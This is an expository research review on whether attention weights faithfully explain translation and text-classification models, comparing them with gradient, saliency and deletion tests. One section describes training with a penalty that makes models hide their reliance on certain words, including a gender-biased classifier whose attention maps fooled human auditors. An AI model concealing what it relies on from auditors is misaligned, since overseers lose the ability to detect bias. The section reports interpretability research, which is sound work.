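| 15% | 0.119 | 0.192 | 0.342 |

None of the methods is accurate, but attention is close to useless for this task. If the sentences averaged 25 words, flagging words at random would score about 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07. A word can evidently receive a lot of attention and still be missing from the translation, much as a text generator attended to *Xbox* but never mentioned it.

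Integrated gradients also gave punctuation a surprisingly large share of the importance in English-to-Japanese translation, 12.0% of the total, although it made up only 9.6% of the source. He and colleagues suggest that punctuation helps the model divide a sentence into groups of words, which it then has to put in a very different order. In English-to-French translation, where the order changes less, punctuation received slightly less importance than its share of the text. For some language pairs, then, the translation may depend on a comma even though attention to it can look like a mistake when compared with a human word alignment.

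### When a word's vector contains its context

Attention can miss an important word, in part because the encoder mixes information from other words into each word's vector. The German noun *Schlange*, for example, can mean a snake or a line of people. In *Die Schlange an der Kasse war lang* ("The line at the checkout was long"), the word *Kasse* ("checkout") indicates that it means a line. Without *an der Kasse*, the sentence could just as well be about a snake. But if the encoder has added information about the checkout to the vector for *Schlange*, the decoder can produce *line* while attending only to *Schlange*. The heatmap would then show no sign that *Kasse* mattered, although deleting it could change the translation.

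Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, examined how a translation model distributes attention in 6,330 German sentences with ambiguous nouns. When a noun was ambiguous, the model gave more attention to the noun itself. They had expected it to give more attention to the surrounding words, which are needed to determine the noun's meaning.

| Average attention weight on the word being translated | Transformer | Recurrent model |
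|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous nouns | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| All nouns | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| All words | 0.57 | 0.48 |

The Transformer translated at least 82% of the ambiguous nouns correctly, so it presumably used information about their context. Tang and colleagues conclude that the nouns' encoder vectors already contained this information.

Their measurements don't rule out other ways for context to reach the decoder. In each layer of the Transformer, they used the highest weight from any of the eight heads, so they would still record a high weight on *Schlange* if one head attended to it while another attended to *Kasse*. The decoder could also get some context from the target prefix if it had already translated the words that determine the meaning, though that wouldn't help in the checkout example, where *Kasse* comes later.

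Raganato and colleagues' experiment with fixed attention patterns gives the conclusion some support. Without its learned encoder heads, their model chose the right translation of ambiguous German words slightly less often, so those heads had evidently added some useful context before the decoder attended to anything.

Context mixing may also help explain why attention did worse than gradients in the deletion tests, since a gradient traced back to the input words can account for the effect of *Kasse* on the vector for *Schlange*.

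### Saliency before and after the encoder

Papi and colleagues computed two kinds of saliency to find out how much context mixing matters in speech-to-text models. Input saliency measures how much each part of the sound affects an output token, and encoder saliency measures how much each encoder output vector affects it. Cross-attention works on those vectors, so if context mixing explains why attention differs from input saliency, attention should match encoder saliency much more closely.

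The tests used three models with Transformer decoders. The first has 125 million parameters and was trained on about 3,000 hours of speech to transcribe English. The other two, with 474 and 878 million parameters, were trained on over 150,000 hours to transcribe English and Italian and translate between them. The test recordings were speeches from the European Parliament, about three hours in English and six in Italian.

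For input saliency, they used a method called SPES. It starts from a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each moment and frequency, and groups it into small patches. It blanks out each patch with a probability of one half and measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token move:

$$\mathrm{KL}_i = \sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{<i}, X)\,\log\frac{P(v \mid y_{<i}, X)}{P(v \mid y_{<i}, \tilde X)} ,$$

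where $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $X$ is the original sound and $\tilde X$ is the sound with patches missing. SPES repeats this 20,000 times, and patches whose absence tends to go with large changes get high scores. For encoder saliency, Papi and colleagues set each encoder vector to zero with a probability of 0.7 and again made 20,000 attempts.

Saliency maps take a lot of computing. Generating the transcripts with the English model took about 2.5 minutes, while generating the saliency maps took about 27 hours. For the largest model, the maps took six to eight days. The model computes attention weights anyway, so it would be convenient if they matched the saliency maps.

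A spectrogram has many frequencies at each moment, whereas attention has a single weight for every 40 milliseconds. Papi and colleagues therefore kept only the highest input saliency in each 40-millisecond stretch. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the attention map and each saliency map. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of numbers have a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

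In the English model, attention averaged over the last layer's heads had a correlation of 0.588 with input saliency, higher than that of any single head. The table gives the correlations for attention averaged over all heads and layers.

| Model and task | Input saliency | Encoder saliency |
|---|---|---|
| English model, transcription | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| Smaller bilingual model, English transcription | 0.633 | 0.706 |
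| Smaller bilingual model, English-to-Italian translation | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| Smaller bilingual model, Italian transcription | 0.539 | 0.594 |
| Smaller bilingual model, Italian-to-English translation | 0.485 | 0.519 |

The largest model's correlations were similar, from 0.49 to 0.62 for input saliency and from 0.57 to 0.72 for encoder saliency. Transcription gave higher correlations than translation of the same language, which Papi and colleagues attribute to translation being more complex. English also gave higher correlations than Italian, possibly because 84% of the training speech was English.

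Attention matches encoder saliency better in every case, as expected if context mixing is part of the problem. But the correlations are still well below 1, so something else must also make attention differ from saliency. One possible cause is that the value vectors vary in length.

The difference between the two columns may also overstate the effect of context mixing. Papi and colleagues had to reduce the input saliency maps, but not the encoder saliency maps, from two dimensions to one. On their development recordings, using the average saliency in each stretch instead of the highest lowered the last layer's correlation from 0.582 to 0.466, even though the attention weights were the same.

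### What a correlation of 0.5 means

Papi and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of about 0.5 between cross-attention and input relevance, and of 0.52 to 0.75 between cross-attention and the relevance of the encoder's vectors. They describe these correlations as percentages of relevance that cross-attention captures, but a correlation of 0.5 doesn't mean that two maps share half their content.

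The square of a correlation gives the proportion of the variance in one set of numbers that a straight-line fit to the other set can explain. The correlations between attention and input saliency, 0.49 to 0.63, correspond to about 24% to 40% of the variance, and those with encoder saliency correspond to about 27% to 57%. Over most of these ranges, attention accounts for less of the saliency than the "half" in the paper's title suggests.

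Even the squared figures measure how well attention predicts variation in a saliency map, not how much of the model's reasoning it reveals. In transcription, the output words follow the order of speech, so attention and saliency both tend to follow a diagonal. A map that only marked when each word occurred would presumably correlate with saliency too. Papi and colleagues didn't compare attention with such a map, so we can't easily tell how much of the agreement goes beyond timing. The link to timing also helps explain how attention can provide good timestamps and still be a poor guide to what the model used.

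The saliency maps are also estimates. Papi and colleagues call SPES a "silver reference" because no perfect reference is available. Where attention and saliency disagree, some of the error may come from the saliency maps.

### Deleting sound

A deletion test lets researchers judge attention and saliency separately, without treating either as the correct answer. Papi and colleagues blanked out the highest-scoring parts of the sound in steps of 5% and measured the word error rate, which compares the transcript with the words spoken. The test score is the area under the error curve, up to a maximum of 100. A high score means that errors rose early, so the parts ranked highest were the ones the model relied on most.

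| Map used to choose what to blank out | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 41.2 |
| Input saliency, one score per moment | 52.9 |
| Input saliency, separate scores for each frequency | 91.3 |

The first two maps are directly comparable because both can only rank moments in time. Saliency does better, so attention misses some of the moments the model depends on.

The much larger gap between 52.9 and 91.3 comes mostly from scoring frequencies separately and has little to do with attention. The most important parts of the sound lie in narrow bands, typically below 2,000 hertz. A map that scores each frequency separately can remove those bands from many words at once. A map with one score per moment has to remove every frequency at that moment, and leaves words spoken at other times intact. Attention has no frequency dimension, so it couldn't reach 91.3 even if it ranked every moment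 perfectly.

SPES also has an advantage in this test, because it computes saliency by blanking out parts of the sound and the test does the same. Integrated gradients had a similar advantage when He and colleagues masked words. Papi and colleagues report no score for blanking out moments at random, so one can't tell how much better than chance 41.2 is.

### Giving the map to another model

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if a map shows which source words a translation model used for each output word, giving that map to a second model should help it produce the same output.

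They computed eight kinds of map from two trained "teacher" models, Marian-MT and the larger mBART. They then trained "student" models from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs per language pair. Each student received the source sentence and one kind of map, which they combined with the student's attention scores before the softmax. They tried adding the map to the scores, averaging the two, replacing the scores with the map, and multiplying the two, which usually worked best.

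Value zeroing, one of the eight methods, is a deletion test inside the model. It sets one token's value vector to zero, leaves the queries and keys unchanged, and measures how much the resulting vector at another position changes. The measurement therefore depends on both the attention weight and the content of the value vector.

The table shows the students' BLEU scores when the researchers multiplied their encoder attention scores by maps from Marian-MT.

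| Map | German-English | French-English | Arabic-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Gradient SHAP, averaged over random reference points | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 |

Attention and value zeroing helped the students most. Random maps and nearly diagonal maps lowered the scores by 2 to 4 points, so the useful maps must contain information about the particular sentence.

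The attention maps from mBART were less reliable, with high values on the last source token for every output token. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues added these maps to the student's scores, the German-English result fell from 26.1 to 25.0. Multiplying the scores by the maps raised it to 39.0, but value zeroing raised it to 51.4. The reason may be that the last token's value vector is close to zero. Setting it to zero would then change little, so value zeroing would give the token a low score.

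In cross-attention, the maps rarely improved translation scores and often lowered them, even though they link source tokens to target tokens as cross-attention does. Multiplying by the attention map left the German-English score almost unchanged at 25.6, but lowered French-English from 27.0 to 19.9 and Arabic-English from 40.7 to 26.3. Replacing the student's cross-attention scores with the attention map brought the results for all three language pairs below 17. The largest gain from any method was 4.7 points, from integrated gradients in French-English.

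Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the maps stop matching the student's output. Each map has one column for every token of a particular translation. If the student generates a different word early on, the later columns describe tokens that it isn't generating, and they make it harder for the student to recover. The encoder doesn't have this problem, because it can use the whole map before the student generates anything.

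### Why the helpful maps may not be faithful

The large gains in the encoder depend on information that a translation model wouldn't normally have. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps from both the source and the human translation, and gave the student these maps even at test time. Such a map can reveal how long the human translation is and which source words each part of it relates to.

In one example from Nourbakhsh and colleagues, the human translation of *Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre* is *I thought that would be the end of it*. Without a map, the student wrote *I thought it was finished*, which is also a good translation. With the value-zeroing map, it wrote *I thought this might be the end of it*. The German doesn't favour *the end of it* over *finished*, so the student probably got that wording from the map. The rise in BLEU therefore reflects, at least in part, how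 much information a map contains about the human translation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues say that the scores are useful only for comparing methods.

They also repeated the experiment with the teacher's translations in place of the human ones. This comes closer to testing faithfulness, because the student now has to reproduce what the teacher did. In German-English, the score without a map was 54.6. Attention raised it to 75.4, value zeroing to 74.2 and integrated gradients to 67.3. But the maps were still computed from a finished translation, so they could reveal part of that translation to the student.

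Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained a separate small Transformer to predict each kind of map from a sentence and its translation, and attention maps were the easiest to predict. The more often this model identified the three most important source tokens for each target token, the higher the students' BLEU scores tended to be, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 across the eight methods. Attention maps may therefore help a student because a Transformer can easily produce and use that kind of pattern. A gradient map could be more faithful to the teacher and still be less useful to the student.

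The choice of layer also affects the score. Multiplying each value by its gradient scored 33.7 on German-English at the model's first layer and 37.7 at the encoder's last layer. Cross-attention also applies to the encoder's output, so some of its lead over the other gradient methods may come from the choice of layer.

He and colleagues found that integrated gradients beat attention, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues found the reverse. The deletion test by He and colleagues is better evidence about what the output depends on, because they removed words from the input of the same model whose attention they were judging. The student experiment by Nourbakhsh and colleagues shows which maps help a different model. A map can help the student by describing the translation well, even if the teacher never relied on the words it highlights.

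## The dispute over attention as explanation

Before researchers compared attention with gradients in translation, others had made the same comparison in text classifiers, models that read a passage and output a label. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, concluded from it that attention weights mostly don't explain a classifier's predictions. Their argument has two premises about what we should see if the weights were faithful explanations:

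- Agreement: the weights should match other measures of how important each word is.
- Uniqueness: very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

Jain and Wallace give the example of a negative film review that a classifier scored 0.01, where 1 would be fully positive. The attention map highlighted the word *waste*, which looks like a good reason for the low score. But they found other attention weights that highlighted *was* instead and gave the same score. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction.

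They tested both premises on classification, question answering and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Their main models had a recurrent encoder that read the text in both directions, one set of attention weights and an output layer. They left sequence-to-sequence models for future work, partly because they thought people wanted explanations from classifiers more often than from translation models.

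### Agreement with other measures

To test agreement, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. These are some of the averages, with a range where the result depended on the predicted label.

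| Task | Attention and gradients | Attention and leaving words out | Attention and gradients, words encoded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

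The last column is for models whose encoder processed each word separately. Agreement was much higher for these models, so the mixing of information between words seems to cause much of the disagreement in the recurrent models.

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, including pairs where neither word matters, and Jain and Wallace admit that this may lower the scores. But the same noise should affect the comparison between the two other measures, which agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention, except on the inference task. Attention and gradients may still agree about the few most important words.

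The best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), accepts these results as convincing. Others have questioned whether attention should have to agree with other explanation methods. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the debate, describes how Neely and colleagues compared attention with five established explanation methods. All six methods agreed with one another only slightly, and Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement shouldn't be a criterion. If attention disagrees with another saliency method, at least one of them must be wrong about the model, and it might be the other method.

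Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a test that did not depend on any other measure being correct. In trained classifiers with five or ten labels, they set some attention weights to 0, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and ran the output layer again. Because they left the encoder's vectors unchanged, the test covers only whether attention identifies the important vectors, which is easier than identifying the important words.

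Removing the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but the effects were often almost the same even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In the vast majority of cases, removing the highest weight didn't change the predicted label. Part of the reason may be that documents often repeat the same evidence.

Serrano and Smith therefore removed weights in ranked order until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention weight did better than a random order, but ranking the weights by their gradients did better still in models with an encoder. In each of the 16 such models, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which again suggests that context mixing is part of the problem.

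They warn that this test would not suit translation, because a translation model chooses among thousands of tokens and a tiny change could make it write *large* instead of *big*. A classifier with five labels changes its answer only when the evidence shifts considerably.

### Whether an explanation must be the only one

For the uniqueness premise, Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They measured the change as the total variation distance,

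$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_1, \hat y_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\left|\hat y_{1,c} - \hat y_{2,c}\right|,$$

where $c$ runs over the labels. For the film review, the median change was 0.006. Many texts changed just as little even when one word had most of the attention. Positive diagnoses of diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in the record give the diagnosis away.

They then searched for an "adversarial" attention distribution, one as different as possible from the original that leaves the prediction almost unchanged. If $\hat\alpha$ is the original distribution and $\tilde\alpha$ the new one, the problem is

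$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \hat\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\hat\alpha)\big)\le\epsilon .$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. Jain and Wallace set the limit $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. They kept the encoder's vectors fixed and adjusted the attention weights by gradient steps, with a heavy penalty for exceeding the limit. They searched for several distributions at once, which also had to differ from one another, and reported the one furthest from the original. For many texts, the JSD between that distribution and the original was close to the maximum.

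In a two-label classifier, it is easy to find different attention weights that give the same prediction, because the prediction depends on a single number, $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the weight on word $t$ and $s_t$ is the score that word's vector would get by itself. Suppose three words have scores of 3, 1 and −1. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a total of 2, and so do weights of 0.75, 0 and 0.25. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so, as Wiegreffe and Pinter point out, there are 179 weights to adjust while keeping just one number the same. If a recurrent encoder has spread the review's negative tone over all its vectors, the scores are all similar, and almost any weights give about the same total.

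Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject the premise. They regard attention as "*an* explanation, not *the* explanation", so a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. Suppose a review calls a film both *terrible* and *boring*, and the model attends only to *terrible*. It might have made the same prediction by attending only to *boring*, but *terrible* could still be the word it used.

Whether this reply works depends on what someone claims the heatmap shows. Attending to *terrible* may have been enough for the prediction, even though attending to *boring* would also have been enough, but the model did not need to attend to *terrible*. Jain and Wallace accept that some users may be satisfied with a sufficient reason, though they think a model should highlight all the plausible ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the uniqueness requirement well defined if an explanation has to show which inputs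 were responsible.

The alternative weights on *was* are a different case, because *was* is not a plausible reason for a negative rating. They probably worked because of context mixing. If the vector for *was* held information about the rest of the review, a heatmap would highlight the wrong word.

### Weights that a model could learn

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that the altered weights are unnatural for the model. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights for each text separately. They didn't show that any trained model would produce such weights, and they admit that the weights might be unlikely given the attention module's parameters.

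The objection is stronger against some results than others. If unnatural weights change a prediction, this may be because the output layer received an unfamiliar vector, but that can't explain why shuffled weights leave a prediction unchanged. The objection applies more to adversarial searches, which can try a huge number of unnatural weightings to find the few that happen to give the same output.

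Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that take account of how models learn:

1. Train the classifier with uniform attention. If it does just as well, it never needed learned weights, and there is no point in asking what they explain. This was nearly true for one news task, where the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.
2. Train the same model from different random starting points and see how much the attention varies. For film review sentences (SST) it varied little. For hospital records without diabetes it varied a lot, so finding very different weights for those records is less surprising.
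3. Train an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible.
4. Give the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately, and see whether they help it.

The adversary minimises

$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ the original model, and KL another measure of the difference between distributions. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the two sets of weights further apart. On all four tasks they examined, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries with an average divergence above 0.4 from the original's attention and practically the same F1 score. For most tasks, pushing the weights further apart made the predictions diverge too, so Jain and Wallace's search had exaggerated how freely attention can vary. On SST, however, the divergence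 could rise with hardly any cost.

This confirms that models can learn very different attention and still make the same predictions, at least in some classification tasks. But the adversary has its own encoder and may compute its predictions differently, so each attention map could be faithful to its own model. Retraining solves the problem of unnatural weights, but the experiment then no longer tests the model whose heatmap people wanted to understand.

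The table gives F1 scores for the uniform training test and the simpler model.

| Model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simpler model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simpler model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
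| Simpler model, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simpler model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model performed better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself, while the adversary's weights usually hurt its performance. Ordinary attention evidently contains information about which words matter for the task. But as with the "student" translators of Nourbakhsh and colleagues, weights that help a second model need not show what the first one relied on.

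### Why a translator needs its attention

Most of these experiments used classifiers that read one text. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argue that attention does much less in such models than in translation models. They trained models with learned or uniform attention weights, and also replaced or shuffled the attention weights of trained models. The table shows accuracy for the first two tasks and BLEU for translation between English and German.

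| Task | Learned attention | Uniform from the start of training | Uniform after training | Shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| Translation, image captions | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Translation, news commentary | 12.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the film review classifier, a word's attention score depends on its encoder vector and on a query that is the same for every text. Vashishth and colleagues compare this kind of attention to a gate, a component that scales each vector up or down. The network can do without the gate because the encoder could learn to make important vectors longer.

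A translator's query is the decoder's state, which changes at every step. With uniform attention, the decoder receives

$$c_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j ,$$

which doesn't depend on $t$. It gets the same average of the source vectors for every word it writes, and has to work out from its own state which part of the sentence to translate next. This brings back the bottleneck of a single fixed vector, which attention was invented to remove.

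Some of the trained translators' drop in score could come from context vectors unlike those they were trained on, which fits the objection about unnatural weights. But the caption translator trained with uniform weights could adapt to them during training and still lost 10.4 points, so learned attention matters for translation.

Accuracy on the inference task collapses under uniform attention weights because of how the model is built. As Vashishth and colleagues describe it, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the words in one sentence, and the other sentence affects only the weights. Uniform weights therefore remove all information about the other sentence, and accuracy falls to about one third, the rate expected from guessing among three labels. The attention weights were essential because they carried that information, whether or not they picked out the words a person would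 consider important.

The researchers also asked people whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. People judged them relevant in 84% of samples for film reviews and 98.5% for short question-answering stories. Accuracy on the film reviews was 91% in samples with the original weights and 84% in samples with shuffled weights. On the stories, it was 98% with the original weights and 24% with shuffled ones. The weights were plausible for both tasks, but only the question-answering model depended heavily on them.

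Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention is interpretable in tasks where it is essential, but their evidence does not establish this. Attention that acts as a gate can still show which vectors get through, and the film review classifier lost 6.3 points when its attention weights were made uniform after training. If shuffling the weights ruins a translation, the decoder needs roughly the right weights, but that does not show that the word with the highest weight explains each output word. Testing this requires looking for different weights that make a translator produce the same word, as Moradi and colleagues did.

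### Training models to hide what they use

A model can also learn to keep its attention away from the words it needs. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, call these words "impermissible" and add a penalty to the training loss:

$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I}\alpha_i\Big),$$

where $I$ is the set of impermissible words. If they receive 94% of the attention, the penalty is $2.8\lambda$. If they receive 1%, it is only $0.01\lambda$. Their share of the attention is the "attention mass".

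Unlike most papers in the debate, this one includes sequence-to-sequence models, with recurrent encoders and decoders. Three models learned the artificial tasks of swapping neighbouring tokens, copying a sequence and reversing it. In these tasks, each output token is determined by a known input token, which is treated as impermissible. The fourth model translated English image captions into German, and its impermissible words were identified using fast-align, a word-alignment tool. Each cell below gives accuracy, or BLEU for translation, followed by the attention mass in per cent.

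| Task | Ordinary attention | Weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) | Strong penalty ($\lambda = 1$) | Uniform attention | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping | 100.0 / 94.5 | 99.9 / 24.4 | 99.8 / 0.03 | 97.8 / 5.2 | 96.4 / 0 |
| Copying | 99.9 / 98.8 | 100.0 / 27.3 | 92.9 / 0.02 | 93.8 / 5.2 | 84.1 / 0 |
| Reversing | 100.0 / 94.1 | 100.0 / 27.6 | 99.8 / 0.01 | 88.1 / 4.7 | 84.1 / 0 |
| Translation | 24.4 / 20.6 | 23.7 / 7.0 | 20.6 / 1.1 | 18.5 / 5.9 | 14.9 / 0 |

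With the strong penalty, the model that reversed sequences gave the necessary token 0.01% of its attention and still got 99.8% of tokens right. The objection about unnatural weights doesn't apply, because the models learned these weights in training.

The translation result is less dramatic. The ordinary translator gave only 20.6% of its attention to the words that fast-align chose, so there was less attention to remove. Reducing this share to 1.1% lowered its score by 3.8 BLEU points, which suggests that the translator couldn't fully replace its usual attention. The altered translator still did better than the models with uniform attention or none.

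The models avoided the penalty in different ways depending on their random starting point. In some, the attention was one or two positions away from the correct token, because the recurrent encoder had carried that token's information to a neighbour. Others put all their attention on the encoder's first vector. An off-by-one attention map may show which vector the decoder used, and it misleads only readers who assume that the vector represents just the word at that position. Koehn and Knowles saw the same shift in a German-English translator that had no such penalty, so it can also arise in ordinary training.

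Pruthi and colleagues also tried the method on classifiers, including one that had learned to use gender to predict whether someone was a physician or a surgeon. Three graduate students looked at its attention maps and thought that gender had influenced 66% of its predictions. A second version, trained with the penalty, still relied on gender for its accuracy, but the students thought that gender had influenced none of its predictions. They rated its highlighted words almost as trustworthy as the first version's, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. The study was small, but it demonstrates that a developer could use attention maps to hide a model's bias from an auditor.

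### Using saliency instead

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone should use attention to explain predictions. They observe that most papers in the debate aim to find which input words mattered for a prediction, and that the person asking is usually a model developer, who needs a faithful answer more than a plausible one. Saliency methods are designed for this and, unlike attention weights, usually account for how the encoder mixes context. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients instead.

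They also dismiss the argument that attention is more convenient, on the grounds that a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. That reply is less convincing for translation, where every output token needs its own map. With the 300 steps of integrated gradients that He and colleagues used, a 30-token translation would take 9,000 gradient computations. Papi and colleagues needed many hours to explain a speech recogniser by perturbing the sound.

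Bibal and colleagues reply that attention is already part of the model, so it would be useful if it could also explain the output, and that the debate has led researchers to develop more faithful kinds of attention. Neither point is a reason to prefer ordinary attention weights for finding important inputs.

The advice to use saliency doesn't settle which method to trust, and Bastings and Filippova don't endorse a particular one. They acknowledge that some saliency methods are unreliable, that deleting words creates unnatural inputs, and that a list of scores can't show how words work together. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on attention alone to determine which input mattered, but saliency maps need testing too. They also consider it legitimate to study attention for other purposes, such as finding out what individual heads do.

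### The debate since 2022

According to Bibal and colleagues, by 2022 researchers were using different tasks, models and definitions of explanation, often without citing one another. Some had added evidence against attention as explanation, some had looked for the cause of the problem, and some had argued that the answer depends on the task. Others were changing how models are trained to make their attention more faithful or closer to what people highlight. The review's table of contributions lists translation experiments for only two papers. It omits the translation experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, listing their work only under text classification.

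One proposed cause is that the weights can themselves carry information. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) call this a "combinatorial shortcut" in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*. For example, a classifier could attend to a comma in positive reviews and to a full stop in negative ones. The later layers could then infer the label from which mark received the attention, although neither mark has anything to do with the film. The inference model of Vashishth and colleagues must have done something similar, since information about the second sentence could reach the classifier only through the weights.

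Bibal and colleagues left open how to evaluate faithfulness. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026) is a recent attempt, which tests explanations of decoder-only language models on cases built so that the researchers know what the model used. In one example, a passage falsely places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If a model that answers *Newport* without the passage answers *Ankara* with it, the model must have used the passage, and a good explanation should highlight *Ankara* there. When the model is given two false passages naming different cities, its answer also shows which passage it used.

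Across five models and four datasets, attention and integrated gradients did poorly in most of these situations. The best method, MechLight, uses findings about a model's internal workings, such as which attention head is most important for using the context. All the methods became less accurate as the text got longer. When there were two passages, attention and MechLight tended to favour the earlier one, while integrated gradients and word deletion favoured the later one.

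These results weaken the case for using gradients as the standard for judging attention. They also suggest that attention may be more informative when researchers know which heads to look at. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a smaller, less encouraging result, again from language models. When a model was told not to use a certain word, its attention was nearly identical whether or not it obeyed. The forbidden word received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and *Do not* received 0.006 in both cases.

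## Replacing the attention weights of a trained translator

When the translator built by Moradi and colleagues produces *accessible* in "we want to make this material accessible to everyone", it puts most of its attention on the German word *verfügbar*. They removed all the attention from *verfügbar* at that step and gave most of it to *alle* ("everyone"), and the model still produced *accessible*. They tested all 139,465 tokens of the model's output to find out how often they could change the attention without changing the word.

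### Altering one step

The model's encoder and decoder are built from LSTMs, recurrent networks that use gates to control what they keep in their state. The model has a single set of attention weights, so altering them doesn't require choosing a head or layer. *Training with Adversaries to Improve Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, 2020) reports a German-English training set of 160,239 sentence pairs.

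The test runs as follows:

1. The model translates a sentence normally, and the experimenters record the attention weights $\alpha_t$ and the chosen word $\hat y_t$ at every step.
2. At step $t$ they substitute other weights $\alpha'_t$ and compute a new context vector, $c'_t = \sum_j \alpha'_{t,j} h_j$. The encoder's vectors $h_j$ and the decoder's state $s_t$ stay as they were.
3. They compute the output probabilities from $s_t$ and $c'_t$ and check whether $\hat y_t$ still comes first.
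4. They restore the original weights and the original word before they go on to step $t+1$.

The last step prevents each change from affecting later words. Vashishth and colleagues altered the weights of trained translators at every decoding step, so the models had to continue from what they had already written under altered weights, which may have contributed to the collapse in BLEU. Moradi and colleagues avoid this build-up of errors, so their results concern single word choices.

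### Three alternatives to the original weights

Trying every possible set of weights is impossible, so Moradi and colleagues chose three substitutions that conflict with the original heatmap:

- Random permutation shuffles the weights and makes sure that a different position gets the highest one.
- Uniform weights give each of the $m$ source positions $1/m$.
- Removing the top weight sets the score of the most attended position to minus infinity. Softmax then gives that position 0 and rescales the others, so weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0, 0.67 and 0.33.

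They also tried four other changes to see how sensitive the model is to its context vector. Not all of these contradict the heatmap, since two of them, for instance, leave the highest weight where it was.

The results differ greatly between content words and function words, such as *the*, *of* and *is*, which have little meaning of their own. The list of function words also includes punctuation and the end-of-sentence token. The table gives the percentage of words that stayed the same.

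| Weights at the altered step | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Random permutation | 33 | 6 |
| Uniform | 53 | 11 |
| Top weight removed | 52 | 15 |
| At least one of these three | 68 | 21 |
| All weights set to 0 | 9 | 0 |
| All weight on the last encoder vector | 20 | 2 |
| All weight on the original top position | 71 | 83 |
| Top weight kept, the rest spread evenly | 86 | 86 |

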